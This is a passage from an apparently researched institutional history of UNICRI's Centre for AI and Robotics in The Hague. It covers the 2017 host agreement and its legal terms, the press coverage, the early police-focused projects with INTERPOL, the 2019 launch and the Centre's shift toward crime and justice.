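No known source states why UNICRI chose The Hague. In its release on the host agreement, UNICRI thanked the Dutch government and the city but did not explain the choice. The Dutch foreign minister also gave no reason when he notified parliament of the treaty in *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Zijlstra, 2017). The closest explanation came at the formal launch two years later, when UNICRI's next director, Bettina Tucci Bartsiotas, called the city "a logical base of operations" (UNICRI, 2019).

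The events suggest she may have meant that a new office for AI and crime would have colleagues nearby in arms control, policing and the security industry. By the time of the announcement, UNICRI had worked in The Hague with the OPCW, HSD and Clingendael. Europol, which has its headquarters there, had sent people to the public debate. Beridze also knew the city from his years at the OPCW.

Money probably mattered as well. UNICRI is funded by voluntary contributions, and its early web page lists the Dutch government and the city as supporters of the Centre. The city's deputy mayor, Saskia Bruines, said at the launch that The Hague wanted to use its position as a city of peace and justice to encourage the development of law, and that she hoped more UN-related organisations would come.

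It is hard to tell whether the partnerships led UNICRI to The Hague or followed from a decision it had already made. UNICRI was already working on a centre when it held its first AI event in the city in November 2015, so it may have organised the events there partly to win local support. Beridze's old ties to the OPCW could explain the first briefing equally well.

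## The host agreement, the opening in The Hague and the formal launch, 2017 to 2019

Cindy Smith signed the host agreement for the United Nations in The Hague on 7 September 2017, nearly a year after announcing the Centre. Johan van der Werff, the Dutch ambassador to international organisations, signed for the Netherlands. The treaty came into force the same day. Six days later the Dutch government published the full text in its official treaty series, the Tractatenblad, as *Gastlandverdrag tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Verenigde Naties* (2017).

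The Dutch parliament did not have to approve the host agreement because of a 1947 law that accepted the UN's general convention on privileges and immunities. The foreign minister, Zijlstra, informed the lower house of the agreement in a two-paragraph letter on 30 November.

### The terms of the host agreement

Most of the agreement's 38 articles concern legal protection, and AI and robotics appear only in the Centre's name. Under Article 2, UNICRI must set up the Centre to carry out functions within UNICRI's existing mandate, which comes from the 1989 statute and later UN decisions about the institute. The treaty therefore gave the Centre no mandate of its own on AI. UNICRI could choose the projects, but they had to serve its work on crime and justice.

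Article 4 makes the Centre a legal person in the Netherlands. It can sign contracts, own property and bring cases in court, with its head acting on its behalf. But Article 11 gives it immunity from every form of legal process unless the UN Secretary-General waives it, and even a waiver does not allow a court to enforce a judgment against the Centre's assets. A landlord owed rent would probably have to use the dispute procedure that Article 33 obliges UNICRI to provide.

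Under Article 6, Dutch police and other officials may enter the Centre's premises on duty only with the consent of its head or someone the head has designated. In a fire or similar emergency, they may presume consent if they cannot reach either person. The Centre must not let anyone use the building to avoid arrest.

Under Article 17, the head of the Centre has the privileges of the head of a diplomatic mission, including immunity from arrest and criminal prosecution. A Dutch citizen or permanent resident in the post would have narrower protection, mainly for official acts. The head of this very small office has ambassadorial status because the Centre is part of the UN. The immunities are not for the head's personal benefit, and the Secretary-General must waive them when they would obstruct justice and a waiver would not harm the Centre.

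The host agreement commits the Netherlands to indirect help, such as tax exemptions, police protection and fair rates for water and electricity, but not to giving the Centre money or a building. Under Article 14 the Centre may raise funds in any way it likes, except that it needs the consent of the Dutch authorities to do so inside the Netherlands. That condition matters because the Centre depends on voluntary contributions.

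The agreement has no fixed term. Under Article 38, it ends if both sides agree, or if the Centre leaves the Netherlands or completes its mandate. Either side can ask for a review, but no clause lets the Dutch government withdraw by giving notice. Verdragenbank's *Host State Agreement* (2017), the government's online record of the treaty, lists no termination.

### Press coverage in September 2017

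Later that month Irakli Beridze, then UNICRI's senior strategic adviser, described the plans to the Dutch newspaper De Telegraaf. The Centre would start with two or three people, according to DutchNews.nl's *UN to set up AI and robot monitoring station in The Hague*, an English summary of the interview. Beridze called it the "first permanent UN office on this subject" and said other UN bodies' AI projects, such as the expert group on military robots, were temporary. The Centre was permanent in the sense that the treaty sets no end date, but its funding was less secure because donors could stop paying.

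The Guardian's story about the Centre was more alarming. IBTimes UK's *Robots and artificial intelligence could destabilise the world, warns UN research institute* cited the Guardian as its source for UNICRI's warning, which it called "scary-as-hell". Futurism also cited the Guardian, under the headline "Artificial Intelligence Could Destabilize World Through Unemployment and War".

Beridze's own words were milder. "If societies do not adapt quickly enough, this can cause instability," he told De Telegraaf, and he named the speed of change as the biggest threat. He also wanted to study the benefits. The word "destabilise" in the headlines had a basis in his remarks, but the headlines left out his condition that societies fail to adapt quickly enough. The reference to war is harder to trace to him. In the remarks that these outlets quote, he mentions military robots only as the subject of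 another UN group. IBTimes UK and Futurism added their own passages about competition between the United States, China and Russia over autonomous weapons.

He also said that the Centre would build a network of experts and start concrete projects that contributed to the Sustainable Development Goals, rather than be a "talking club". He said it would not call for "a ban or a brake on technologies". This position set the Centre apart from the more than 100 leaders in AI and robotics who had urged the UN a month earlier to act against lethal autonomous weapons.

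It also went further than UNICRI's usual language about balancing risks and benefits. Research into both might show that a particular machine, such as a police weapon, should be illegal, but before the research had begun, Beridze appeared to rule out asking for a ban. He may have meant only that the Centre would not oppose whole technologies, leaving it free to object to particular uses.

### First partners and projects

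On 2 July 2018, UNICRI (2018) announced a "strategic partnership" with 1QBit, a quantum computing company with headquarters in Vancouver and a team of 70. 1QBit's president had spoken at UNICRI's event in New York in 2016. The company agreed to support the Centre in developing activities and "innovative tools", but UNICRI did not say whether this meant money, staff or software.

In *Building Trust in AI*, a set of slides from 2018, Beridze also proposed a project outside policing, on automation in developing countries and transition economies. He feared that AI would displace workers there, leading to instability, migration and crime. Each country's foreign ministry would name a contact for AI. The project would start with a general assessment of the effects and then examine one pilot country in depth. National authorities would help write a "roadmap" of concrete actions.

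This closely resembles the procedure for CBRN National Action Plans, and the slides listed UNICRI's more than 55 CBRN partner countries as a resource for the work. The Centre's best-documented early project, however, was about the police.

On 11 and 12 July 2018 the Centre and INTERPOL held a meeting in Singapore on AI and robotics for law enforcement. Companies demonstrated facial recognition and other products, and Singapore's police described their patrolling robots, according to INTERPOL's *Tackling future policing challenges with AI robotics*. The organisers asked police delegates to bring posters about systems their forces were developing or might develop. Examples from the meeting included software to spot stolen cars, virtual autopsies, forecasts of where crime will occur, and a fully autonomous tool to identify and fine online scammers.

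The organisers called the meeting the first global one on artificial intelligence and robotics for law enforcement, but no police representatives came from Africa or the Americas. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics for Law Enforcement* (2019), the resulting report by UNICRI and INTERPOL, counts 47 participants from 20 countries. The 25 police representatives came from Asia, Northern Europe and Oceania. There were 14 people from industry, five academics and only three from civil society, although privacy and ethics were among the main topics. Five of the 47 participants were women, an imbalance the organisers said they should correct at future events.

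The report, published on 21 March 2019 (UNICRI, *New Report*, 2019), describes police as mainly interested in narrow AI, meaning systems that do one specific task well, and in semi-autonomous machines that keep a human involved. These are far from the superintelligence that Bostrom had discussed in New York, which has an entry in the report's glossary. The main text says that systems at or beyond human level "may one day be a reality" but calls human-level intelligence "a distant notion".

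As examples of misuse, UNICRI and INTERPOL again cited the Tokyo drone and added a stronger case, the Islamic State's attacks on people with drones used as flying bombs, though the report does not claim that these drones were autonomous. Like Beridze in Diplomat Magazine, they conceded that evidence of criminal use was lacking, but they expected misuse to grow as the technology became cheaper and easier to use. They took examples of possible misuse from a 2018 study in which 26 researchers imagined automated phishing, armed drones that recognise faces and fake videos of politicians. They also recommended a study of "new crimes" involving AI, which would have helped to provide the missing evidence.

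The report's advice on how much the police need to understand about AI is less convincing. UNICRI and INTERPOL compared AI to the car, which police forces adopted in the early 1900s without having to know how an engine works. But AI, unlike a car, can supply evidence against people. If software marks a person as a suspect, the officer needs some idea of how it reaches its results and how often it is wrong. UNICRI and INTERPOL also advised police chiefs that automated analysis should be able to "stand up to scrutiny by the courts", which is difficult if nobody in the force can explain it.

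UNICRI presented the report at UN headquarters on 2 April 2019, at an event it convened with INTERPOL, Georgia, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. By UNICRI's count, 150 people attended. Speakers and panellists included representatives of the New York police, a NATO agency, Google, 1QBit and PredPol, an American company that sold crime-forecasting software. At the Cambridge workshop two years earlier, Kay Firth-Butterfield had warned that such forecasting could seriously damage civil liberties.

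The New York event addressed that kind of concern. Participants discussed human rights, the need to explain what AI systems do, and "putting policy before practice". Bettina Tucci Bartsiotas, by then UNICRI's director, said that police and security agencies must never lose sight of human rights law because "the risk of harm is too great". She admitted that turning legal principles into code would not be easy.

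### The launch at the Peace Palace

The formal launch took place on 10 July 2019 at the Peace Palace, the seat of the International Court of Justice. UNICRI organised it with the Dutch foreign ministry and the city of The Hague, and invited ambassadors, international organisations, academics and companies. Pascalle Grotenhuis, the ministry's director of protocol, expressed its support. Neil Sahota of IBM gave the keynote on "demystifying AI" and welcomed the Centre's attention to the police, the judiciary and other parts of criminal justice.

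UNICRI thanked the Dutch foreign ministry, the city of The Hague and 1QBit for supporting the Centre, but gave no amounts. It had also given no figure when it announced the 1QBit partnership, or when it listed the Netherlands among the main donors to the whole institute in 2017. It is therefore hard to judge how much the Centre depended on any one of the three. The Dutch government decided on its funding separately from the treaty and could end it without ending the Centre's legal status.

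### When the Centre opened

The Centre probably did not have a working office when the host agreement was signed in September 2017, although UNICRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026) states that UNICRI "opened" the Centre that month. The treaty obliges UNICRI to establish a centre, which suggests that it had not yet done so, and DutchNews.nl reported that month that the UN was "to open" the office. Beridze later wrote that the agreement was "paving the way for opening" the Centre. UNICRI's summary of its work in 2017 does not list The Hague among its offices, though the list may be incomplete.

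The Centre was active by July 2018, since it had a corporate partner and was holding a meeting with INTERPOL. None of these accounts gives the day staff began work in The Hague.

The Centre was already open in The Hague when UNICRI held the launch ceremony in July 2019. UNICRI announced the ceremony as a celebration of the Centre's "presence" in the city and its work so far. UNICRI's *Interviews* (2020) quotes the deputy mayor's remarks at the launch as if she had made them when UNICRI established the Centre in 2017.

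The Dutch government's staff list, Rijksoverheid's *UNICRI*, gives 1 March 2019 as the date Beridze took up his post as head, although he had already signed his 2018 slides as "Head of Centre". The host agreement defines the head as the person appointed by the Secretary-General and requires the Centre to notify the Dutch government of an official's appointment within eight days. The list may therefore record Beridze's formal appointment to a job he was already doing.

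The evidence indicates that UNICRI founded the Centre in September 2017, had it running by mid-2018 and formally launched it in July 2019. The Centre may have opened in 2017, but the signing of the host agreement does not prove that it did.

### From AI governance to crime and justice

During these two years, UNICRI also changed how it described the Centre's purpose. Its notice of the signing began with what AI could do for health, education, energy, social welfare and the environment, then mentioned crime prevention and security. The Centre would monitor global developments, contribute to policy making and build consensus among governments, companies and other groups. UNICRI presented the Centre as an achievement of a programme to advance discussion of how to govern AI and robotics, and did not limit that discussion to crime.

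At the launch in 2019, UNICRI committed the Centre to understanding the technology "from the perspective of crime, justice and security". The Centre would also explore uses for social good that were consistent with human rights, which the 2017 notice had not mentioned. The change was gradual. On an undated web page from between the notice and the launch, UNICRI already referred to "crime and security" but still promised to advance the wider discussion of AI governance.

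UNICRI did not explain the change. The host agreement may have contributed, since it tied the Centre to the institute's mandate on crime and justice. Practical limits probably mattered too, because two or three people could hardly follow AI in medicine, energy and education around the world, and their main partner had become a police organisation that wanted help with its own problems.

The narrower purpose made the loss of control over AI that Bostrom had warned about less relevant to the centre's work, since a laboratory may cause it without breaking any law. UNICRI's aims remained ambitious, however. In 2017 it had promised better understanding, and in 2019 it added the aim of contributing to "a future free of violence and crime".

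As of 2026, Beridze still heads the Centre, which works with police, courts and prisons on subjects such as deepfakes, facial recognition and online child abuse. The Dutch government's list includes him and three colleagues.
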